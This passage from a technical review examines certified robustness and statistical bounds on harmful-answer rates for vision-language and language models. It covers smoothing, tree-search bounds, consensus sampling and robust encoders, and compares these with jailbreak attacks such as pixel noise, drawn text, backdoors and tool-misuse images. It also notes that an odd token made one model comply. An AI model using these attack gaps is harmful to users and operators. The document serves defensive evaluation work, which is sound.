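The mathematics also allows a tester to replace the filter with a VLM and a judge. Chen and colleagues describe this option for text models but warn that useful certificates may be hard to obtain. One reason is the low threshold. A filter can reasonably reject an input because of one unsafe verdict in 22,000, but a guarantee that at least one answer in 22,000 is harmless would be useless. The guaranteed share of harmless answers has to be high, but with a masking rate of 0.25, it can't exceed 25% after a single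 token changes. Guaranteeing 90% would require masking at least 90% of the tokens, and the VLM could then hardly read the prompt.

### Changes of shape, size or style

Some changes to an image, such as a different shape or style, are easy to name but large in any pixel norm. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, ICML 2026) certifies CLIP's robustness to such changes. CLIP picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's.

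The user describes the change with two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". CLIP turns each into a vector, and the two vectors span a plane. The method splits the image's vector into a part within this plane and a remainder. It then rotates the first part towards the target prompt and leaves the remainder alone. The angle $\varphi$ measures how far the change has gone. Along this path, the difference between the scores of any two labels has the form

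$$A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

so one can solve for the exact angles at which the label changes, without sampling. For one photograph, the label stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then became "samosa". Moving the dumplings onto a plate never changed the label.

The calculation is exact for the path, but real photographs may not follow it. Yang and colleagues compared the path with sequences of images that showed the change gradually, and measured how much the two differed in the share of the path on which the label stayed the same. For changes of texture in generated pet pictures, the average difference was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for a method that blends two images. For changes of viewpoint in real aircraft photographs, it was 26.8 points.

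They also derive a bound that tolerates a mismatch of up to $\delta$ between matching image and text vectors. Users have to choose $\delta$, because measuring it would need additional annotation. The bound cannot certify anything once $\delta$ reaches 1, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5. Matching images and captions in CLIP usually have a similarity well below that.

The experiments involve classifying images of pets, flowers, food, cars, aircraft, textures and human actions. The model chooses from a fixed list of labels, and the certificate covers one named change rather than every change within a radius. The same method could test whether a CLIP-based image filter keeps the label "hateful" when a photograph is turned into a cartoon. It doesn't apply to a VLM's written answers, which have no fixed set of label vectors to compare.

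## 2025 to 2026: Bounding the rate of harmful answers directly

A smoothed VLM passes the usual threshold of 0.5 even if 49% of its answers to noisy copies of an input are toxic. That threshold suits an image classifier, which returns only the most common label. But if a VLM returns one of those answers at random, about half of its users will see toxic text.

An attacker can also try again. If each answer is toxic with probability $q$, independently of the others, then $k$ tries produce at least one toxic answer with probability

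$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If the rate of toxic answers $q$ is 49%, ten tries will almost always produce at least one, and even at 1%, a hundred tries will do so 63% of the time. A useful safety guarantee therefore has to show that toxic answers are rare, which requires an upper bound on $q$ itself.

### What 1,000 harmless answers prove

The Clopper–Pearson method, which Seferis and colleagues use for a lower bound on the harmless share, also gives an upper bound on the toxic rate. Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent answers and finds $x$ toxic ones. The upper bound $\bar q$ is the rate at which a count of $x$ or lower would have only a small probability $\alpha$:

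$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar q^{\,i}(1-\bar q)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

If no answer is toxic, only the first term remains, and the solution is

$$\bar q = 1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

For 1,000 harmless answers and $\alpha=0.05$, the upper bound is 0.3%. (A two-sided interval uses half of $\alpha$ for a lower bound, which raises the figure to 0.37%.) In the earlier bus example, 3 toxic captions out of 100 give an upper bound of 7.6%, compared with the observed 3%. The tester has to fix $n$ in advance, because stopping as soon as the count looks good invalidates the confidence level.

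At a true rate of 0.3%, an attacker with 1,000 tries has a 95% chance of getting at least one toxic answer, because the bound is the rate at which 1,000 answers would all be harmless only 5% of the time. A test with no toxic answers therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed at most 5% of the time, the tester needs about 58,000 answers, all harmless.

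Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, measure safety by how many answers a model gives before its first unsafe one, and predict a lower bound on that number for each prompt. Because an unsafe answer may not appear within any practical number of samples, they use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times when some observations end before the event.

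### Searching the tree of answers

Sampling is a slow way to find rare harmful answers, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a search instead. For a fixed prompt, a language model's possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the model gives the probability of every branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability that an answer begins with those tokens.

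Suppose the model starts with "Sure" with probability 0.002 and then continues to a harmful phrase with probability 0.5. The toxic rate is then at least 0.001. A second harmful branch with probability 0.0004 raises this lower bound to 0.0014, because the two branches don't overlap. The bound holds with certainty rather than at some confidence level, even if the search has covered little of the tree of possible answers. It requires a judge that labels an answer harmful whenever its beginning is harmful, whatever follows.

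Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with a "harmful direction", the difference between the average internal vectors of 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The search favours probable partial answers whose internal vectors point in this direction. At each step it expands the best candidate into its most likely next tokens. Half of the budget goes to this search, and half to extending promising beginnings with their most likely continuation. If the harmful direction is wrong, the search finds less, but the bound remains valid.

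They gave their method and plain sampling 1,000 tokens each. Plain sampling found no harmful answer in any of the four tests. The table gives the highest lower bound across temperatures and other settings, and the range of 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bounds.

| Request and model | Highest lower bound from the search | Upper bounds from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive ingredients, "authorised" use (Phi-4) | 0.00000000000003 | 25% to 28% |
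| Explosive ingredients, for a bomb (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.0000006 | 4% to 5% |
| Software for breaking into Wi-Fi (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.00000004 | 9% |
| Ways to rob a bank (Llama 3.2 3B) | 0.0000013 | 9% to 12% |

If the lower bound were the true rate, an attacker might need 750,000 tries on average to get a harmful answer to the bank robbery request, but the search found harmful answers within 1,000 tokens. In one experiment, it found that the model complied after an odd token, "IAA", which was improbable but always among the ten likeliest. Developers can use such examples in further training.

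The bounds are so far apart, though, that the bank-robbery rate could be one in a million or one in ten. The upper bounds are high mainly because 1,000 tokens cover so few answers. An upper bound of 26% corresponds to only 12 harmless answers. A larger sample would lower the upper bounds quickly, whereas more searching can only raise the lower bound, so the search can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

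The pseudocode for the second half of the search also has a flaw. It never removes a harmful branch after counting it, so the next pass would select the same branch and count it again. The published figures are valid lower bounds only if the actual program avoids this.

### Bounds from both sides

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gets an upper bound from the same tree by also tracking the harmless answers. Its program always expands the most probable unfinished answer. If it has found 6% of the total probability to be toxic and 80% to be harmless, the remaining 14% could be either, so the toxic rate lies between 6% and 20%. The paper proves that this order of expansion resolves every answer above a chosen probability in the fewest possible steps.

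Wadhwa and colleagues tested toxicity on 300 prompts that combined provocative openings with jailbreak instructions, limiting answers to 32 tokens. On average, the toxic rate was between 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B and between 68% and 97% for Gemma 3 12B. They call a prompt safe if the model has at least a 90% chance of giving a harmless answer, and they could prove this for 142 of the 300 prompts with Qwen3-4B but for only one with Gemma. A prompt that barely meets this standard still gives an attacker a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

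Verifying a prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, the method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling baseline did. But that baseline uses samples inefficiently, because it adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it draws. The same budget of 2,500 tokens is enough to sample 78 full-length answers, and if all are harmless, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the toxic rate is below 4% with 95% confidence. For a model that is nearly always harmless, it is hard to do better than counting toxic answers this way, unless the tester needs certainty. The method's tree also grows quickly with answer length, while the number of answers needed for counting stays the same.

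Both tree methods need the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can use them only on open models. Both bound the rate of harmful answers for one fixed prompt. Neither paper tests a VLM, although a fixed image and prompt define a tree of answers just as a text prompt alone does.

### Averages over many inputs

Wadhwa and colleagues also draw prompts at random, count how many are provably risky, and use Clopper–Pearson to bound the risky share of the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of the toxicity prompts are risky for Gemma and at least 14% for Qwen3-4B. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues bound the probability of catastrophic answers over random multi-turn conversations.

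One study of this kind, *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), does cover VLMs, though it tests for driving mistakes rather than toxicity. It used 200 simulated driving scenes per test of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL and computed 95% intervals for the share of correct answers. When Qwen2-VL was asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, the interval was 78% to 88% in good weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

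These figures are all averages over inputs that the tester draws at random, so they don't cover an attacker who picks the worst prompt or scene.

### Changing how the system picks its answer

An operator can try to lower the rate, rather than measure it, by combining several models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposed a method that needs no judge. It assumes that some of the models are safe but doesn't require knowing which ones.

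With three models, of which at least two are safe, the system picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then computes the probability of that answer under each of the three models. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest values divided by the average of all three. If the values are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, the system accepts the answer 95% of the time. If they are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.598, as they might be for a toxic answer that only one corrupted model is likely to give, it accepts 0.5% of the time. After a fixed number of rejections, the system abstains. The risk stays comparable to that of the safest models, but the system will abstain most of the time unless the safe models overlap in the answers they give.

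Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, set out to remove the abstentions. Their Reliable Consensus Sampling works the same way until all $R$ rounds have failed. It then goes back to the rejected answers, keeps those that came closest to acceptance, and returns the one with the most support from the models that favour it most. With $n$ models, of which $s$ are safe, they bound the probability of an unsafe answer by

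$$R\,\mu + (1-Z)^R\rho.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average risk of the safe models, $Z$ measures the overlap, and $\rho$ is the risk in the fallback phase. They treat the second term as negligible and conclude that for $R \le n$ the total risk is essentially at most $n\mu$.

The second term isn't always negligible. In an example with five models and five rounds, three models are identical and never toxic, so $\mu=0$, while an attacker makes the other two put all their probability on one toxic answer. The original method never accepts that answer, because the three lowest probabilities for it are all zero, and it abstains 13% of the time. In those cases, the new method falls back on the five rejected answers and keeps three. If the toxic answer is among those three, the method returns it, because the two corrupted models support it with probability 1. This happens in about 9% of all runs, although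 the claimed bound is essentially zero. Larger groups don't solve this, because the chance of reaching the fallback stays near 13% if the safe models have a bare majority and $R=n$.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports a "safe rate" of 82.9% for its new method and 20.4% for the original. But this rate is the share of runs that return an answer from a safe model, whatever the answer contains, so abstentions lower it. The original method abstained in 72% of runs, and 72% of the answers it returned came from safe models. The experiments simulated unsafe models by distorting the probabilities of safe ones.

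Both consensus methods bound risk relative to the safe models' risk at the same input. This bound helps little if an altered image makes all the models produce toxic output at once. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that the effect of such images partly transfers from one VLM to another. Kalai and colleagues tested their method on image generation, and Cui and colleagues used text models.

### A low rate for every nearby input

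Testing alone doesn't bound the rate of harmful answers on inputs the tester never tried. For text, Chen and colleagues give a lower bound $\tau$ on the probability of a harmless answer that holds for every prompt within $d$ token changes of the original. They prove that this bound, like Cohen's radius, can't be improved without knowing more about the model than its share of harmless answers at the original prompt.

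As in the experiment with hateful memes, the text bound is useful only at a very low threshold. In tests on safety detectors, the average certified radius was 1.64 tokens at a threshold of 0.0046%, 0.89 tokens at 1%, and zero at 10%. The 0.0046% threshold is a Clopper–Pearson bound, the upper limit at 99% confidence when 100,000 noisy copies of a harmless prompt produce no false alarms. If the noise replaces tokens at random and every possible noisy copy gets a harmless answer, no edit can produce a toxic one, because the noise can turn any prompt into any other of the same length. But no finite sample can prove that the rate of toxic answers is exactly zero.

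Images allow a stronger result because Gaussian noise overlaps more. Suppose an operator adds fresh noise to every submitted image, runs the VLM once and returns that answer, without any vote. A tester counts toxic answers to noisy copies of one image with one prompt and computes the upper bound $\bar q$. By the shifted-probability bound of Cohen and colleagues, the toxic rate for any image within an L2 distance of $r$ is at most

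$$q_r=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar q)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

An attacker with $k$ tries then succeeds with probability at most $1-(1-q_r)^k$, even if each try uses a different image within the radius. The table assumes noise of $\sigma=0.5$, 95% confidence and a test that produced no toxic answers.

| Image change | Toxic rate after 1,000 harmless answers | Success in 100 tries | Toxic rate after 100,000 harmless answers | Success in 100 tries |
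|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 26% | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 71% | 0.022% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 98% | 0.13% | 12% |

All figures are upper limits. They cover every image within a stated distance and account for repeated attempts, as a user would want, but they are low only if the model almost never gives toxic answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are toxic, the upper bound on the toxic rate is about 6% for the original image and 15% after a change of 0.25. A hundred tries could then produce at least one toxic answer almost every time.

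To be complete, the bound must also account for toxic answers that the judge misses, so the tester divides $\bar q$ by one minus the judge's highest plausible miss rate. To cover several prompts, the tester must split the 5% error probability among them, and the bound still doesn't cover prompts outside the list. If the attacker can also edit the prompt, the tester needs the joint image-and-text bound of Delattre and colleagues, which has the same weakness as the text bounds.

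None of these works reports such a rate for a VLM. Seferis and colleagues come closest. They count harmless verdicts over noisy copies for LLaVA and Llama 3.2, which would give $\bar q$ and $q_r$ directly, but they use the counts to compute radii for a majority verdict. Testing at the scale of the table's right-hand columns would be slow, taking about an hour per image and prompt on their hardware.

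## How real attacks compare with what is certified, 2023 to 2026

The toxic-rate bounds above cover image changes with an L2 size of up to 0.5. Attackers of VLMs usually limit the change to each colour value instead. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of $\varepsilon$ per value allows an L2 size of up to

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\,\varepsilon.$$

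| Limit per colour value | Largest L2 size |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.52 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 24.3 |
| 64/255 | 97 |
| 128/255 | 195 |

An attack does not have to use its whole budget. If an attack with a budget of 16/255 spread its changes evenly between −16 and +16 brightness steps, their L2 size would be about 14 instead of 24.3. Larger images widen the gap again, because at 336 × 336 pixels the same budget allows an L2 size of up to 36.5.

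### Certified radii on the same scale

Li and colleagues tested Retention-I against an attack with a budget of 16/255. The score can't exceed 1.2533, so even a valid theorem could not have covered this attack. At the image resolution used, the attack budget is about 42 times MiniGPT-4's average score and 100 times LLaVA's.

The attack's success rates therefore neither support nor refute the theorem, and their agreement with the models' average scores is purely empirical.

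Smoothing has a sound proof but a similar problem of scale. If all 1,000 noisy copies of an image get harmless answers at $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is 1.37 at 95% confidence, or 1.23 at the 99.9% that Seferis and colleagues used. To certify a radius of 24.3 with the same number of copies, a tester would need a $\sigma$ of about 9. Noise that strong destroys the image, because after clipping to the range from 0 to 1, a white value stays white half the time and a black value turns white 46% of the time.

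Keeping $\sigma$ at 0.5 and drawing more samples wouldn't work either, because the tester would need more than $10^{500}$ harmless answers. Delattre and colleagues reached average image radii of nearly 4 for their meme filter, but only with a rule that rejects an input if one noisy copy in 22,000 is unsafe. Even those radii are smaller than the 6.1 needed for a budget of 4/255.

### What a small radius rules out

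A radius of 1.37 covers a change of one brightness step to any four fifths of the colour values, or of ten steps to about 1,200 of them. It also covers rounding to the nearest step, which moves an image by at most 0.76. An operator can therefore be sure that changes this small won't flip the majority verdict.

Some successful attacks are this small. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues drew toxic text from LLaVA using image changes with an average L2 size of 0.86. If a smoothed LLaVA had been certified to a radius of 1.37 on the same starting images and prompts, a change of size 0.86 could not have flipped its vote.

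### Which attacks a certificate can reach

In their survey, Jain and colleagues list 65 papers on attacks and weaknesses, 58 of which involve images or video. They sort attacks by the attacker's goal, but for certificates the kind of change to the input matters more. The table pairs some of the survey's success rates with the certificate that comes closest to covering each attack.

| Kind of attack | Success rate in the survey | Closest certificate |
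|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, with access to the model's parameters | Over 88% | L2 radius, if the noise is faint enough |
| Patches and other triggers placed in a scene | 44% to 62% | A limit on the number of changed regions |
| Text drawn in the image | 82.5% on average | L2 radius, if the text is almost invisible |
| Meaningful images that create a harmful context | 85% to 91% | None |
| Image noise combined with a rewritten prompt | Up to 68% on MiniGPT-4 | Joint budget of faint noise and a few tokens |
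| Harmful cues spread across video frames | Up to 96.5% | L2 radius over all frames together |

These rates come from different models, prompts and judges, and several are best cases, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. But they suggest that an attacker loses little by choosing a method that no certificate covers. Such methods can also be easier to use, since many need no access to the model's parameters. In 36 of the 65 papers, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers.

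Strong pixel noise differs from faint noise only in size. At 64/255, its L2 norm can reach 97, far beyond any radius reported for a VLM.

If drawn letters cover 1% of an image's pixels and turn them from white to black, the change has an L2 size of 38.8. To fit within a radius of 1.37, the letters could differ from their background by at most 9 of the 255 brightness steps. A certificate with that radius may therefore exclude some nearly invisible writing, but not writing that a person would easily read. A patch of the same area and contrast has the same L2 size. Counting changed regions suits patches better, but MMCert, which works that way, certified none of the hateful memes.

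An attacker who uses a provocative image doesn't start from a harmless photograph, so there is no perturbation to measure. An operator could certify a radius around the attacker's own image only if the model's answer to it is harmless, and the certificate would then cover just near-copies of that image.

Rewritten prompts fall outside the certificates for a similar reason. A rewrite can change nearly every token, whereas the meme filter tolerated less than one replaced token on average. In a conversation, each answer also becomes part of the next prompt, so a small change in the first turn can produce very different prompts later. A certificate for one turn therefore doesn't carry over to the next.

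Certificates do cover some backdoors, which attackers plant by tampering with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input. Jain and colleagues list a success rate above 97% for a backdoor that required poisoning only 0.2% of the data. Cohen's theorem holds for any model, including a poisoned one, so a trigger within the certified radius can't change the vote, but a clearly visible trigger is too large to fit within that radius.

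According to Jain and colleagues, certification applies most naturally to individual components such as the image encoder, and certifying a complete VLM remains challenging. That seems too pessimistic about how much of a VLM can be certified, since Seferis and colleagues certified the vote of a complete VLM with a judge. Certification is limited more by the size and kind of perturbation it can cover.

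Most of the models tested date from 2023 to 2025, so these success rates are a poor guide to models released in late 2026. Newer models may refuse more often, but they may also read text in images better, which would help attackers who put instructions there.

A high score on ordinary images is weak evidence that a model can withstand altered ones. GPT-4V's Retention-I of 1.206 was close to the maximum, yet the survey lists a 45% success rate for an attack that used small changes to images to make the model describe them wrongly. The same attack succeeded on 22% of images with Google's Bard and 86% with Baidu's ERNIE. These rates count wrong descriptions, not toxic ones.

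### Image encoders trained on attacks

Developers can also make the model itself harder to fool, without a proof. The main method is adversarial training, which solves two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ to image $x$ that causes the largest error $\mathcal{L}$ against the correct answer $y$. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error. The inner search is an attack and may miss the worst change, so a low training error doesn't certify that the model is robust.

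Most LLaVA-type VLMs use CLIP as their image encoder. Two earlier defences, FARE and Sim-CLIP, briefly retrain CLIP on attacked images while keeping its output close to the original, so that it still fits an existing VLM. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argued that staying close to the original CLIP limits the gain in robustness. They took two larger encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, that other researchers had adversarially trained on web-scale image-caption data, and trained LLaVA-1.5 to use them. All these defences were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

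To test for toxicity, they used the image attack of Qi and colleagues with about 1,200 provocative prompts. They counted an answer as toxic if Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored it above 0.5. In June 2026 three of the same researchers followed up with *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, which also trains the rest of the VLM on attacked images. The table gives the number of toxic answers at each attack budget.

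| Image encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| ViT-H | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| ViT-G | 139 | 137 | 231 |
| Robust encoder plus adversarial training of the VLM (2026) | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, which is four times the budget used in training and far outside any certified radius, replacing CLIP with ViT-G reduced the toxic share from about 48% to 12%. At 128/255, the share with ViT-G was still only about 19%. That figure comes from the appendix of the 2025 paper. The main text presents the 64/255 counts as results for 128/255, which makes ViT-G look better at the highest budget than the appendix does. As in the Retention-I tests, the counts include answers that would have been toxic without an attack.

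The CLIP row also shows that attacks are an unreliable measure of the worst case. The number of toxic answers fell from 573 at a budget of 16/255 to 541 at 128/255, even though every image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. Apart from random variation, the larger budget should have produced at least as many toxic answers, so the search evidently missed a better attack. It may also have missed better attacks against the robust encoders.

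The ranking of two defences under attack can also reverse as the perturbation size changes. Sim-CLIP did better than FARE at 16/255 and 128/255 but much worse at 64/255, and at 128/255 FARE did worse than ordinary CLIP. Even small certified radii are useful here. If a tester uses the same noise, prompts, judge and number of samples for both defences, comparing their radii doesn't depend on how effective an attack's search was. However, the comparison applies only to the smoothed versions of the defences, and only to small changes to the original image.

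The 2026 paper also has a row for a robust encoder without further adversarial training. All 21 counts in that row match those Malik and colleagues reported for ViT-H, although the paper describes its encoder as a smaller network with a different training history. Two different networks are unlikely to agree on all 21 counts, so only the row with adversarial training of the VLM adds evidence. The drop from 217 to 196 toxic answers at 16/255 may partly reflect a change of encoder.

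The paper's results on ordinary tasks show more clearly when this training helps. It lowered the average caption score on unaltered images from 100 to 55 for a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, and the strongest attack still reduced performance to almost nothing. When the model already had a robust encoder, the training raised accuracy on questions about attacked images from 25.9% to 30.2% at a budget of 8/255, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 51.9% to 49.4%.

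Robust encoders help less against attacks that don't rely on pixel noise. Malik and colleagues tested HADES, which moves the harmful part of a request into the image as drawn text and adds a harmful picture. The attack succeeded on 62% of 600 requests with ordinary CLIP, compared with 48% and 45% with the robust encoders ViT-G and ViT-H.

Part of that reduction could come from the VLM reading text in images less accurately. On a test of questions about such text, accuracy fell from 44% with CLIP to about 25% with either robust encoder. But HADES still succeeded 56% of the time with Sim-CLIP, which reads just as poorly, so this can't be the whole explanation. A company that needs its VLM to read documents would lose much of that ability in exchange for this protection.

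Adding random noise to each submitted image without taking a vote takes less computation than smoothing with a vote. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that this raised an ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the robust models. It worked even when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies while building the image. The benefit did not extend to attackers who had full access and adapted to the entire defence, whom a smoothing certificate does cover within its radius.

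### What a certificate adds to a safety case

A deployed vision-language model usually has filters around it, and one may screen the request while another screens the answer. Smoothing treats whatever it tests as a single function, so a tester can run the complete system, including the filters, on noisy copies of an input and measure how often a toxic answer reaches the user. A blocked request counts as non-toxic.

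The proof covers the complete system only if every component that reads the image receives the noisy version. An input filter that reads the original image may change its decision after a tiny edit, and the theorem doesn't limit that change. But such a filter can only block requests, so it can't make an answer more toxic. The tester can therefore leave it out of the calculation, and the resulting upper bound on the toxic rate still holds with the filter on.

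The safety case could then include the bound calculated earlier from 100,000 harmless answers: with 95% confidence, no image change of L2 size up to 0.5 raises the toxic rate for this image and prompt above 0.13%. An auditor can check the conditions this bound depends on, including the judge's miss rate and the noise in the deployed system, and the developer can repeat the calculation after an update.

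Testing the complete system also avoids the common shortcut of multiplying the model's rate of toxic answers by the filter's miss rate. If a VLM gives toxic answers 1% of the time and a filter misses 10% of toxic answers, this gives a rate of 0.1%, which is correct only if the filter misses the answers to this attack as often as it misses others. That assumption may not hold, because attackers look for inputs that defeat both the model and the filter. Within the certified radius, a direct bound on the complete system does not need this assumption. Beyond the radius, the developer has to measure how the filters perform against each kind of attack.

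Adding a strong encoder doesn't always help, because an attacker may still be able to work through a weaker one. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both ViT-G and ordinary CLIP, its caption score under an attack of 4/255 was 18, compared with 93 with ViT-G alone.

The safety case for drawn text, provocative images, rewritten prompts and long conversations has to rely on attack tests, measured filter performance and monitoring after release. Limiting repeated attempts also helps.

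A toxicity judge may also be checking the wrong thing if the VLM can use tools such as a calendar or a browser. Jain and colleagues list a 98% success rate for altered images that made a model misuse its tools, and the accompanying text could be polite. A tester could replace the toxicity judge with one that checks the tool command. The smoothing theorem would still apply, but only for equally small changes to the image.
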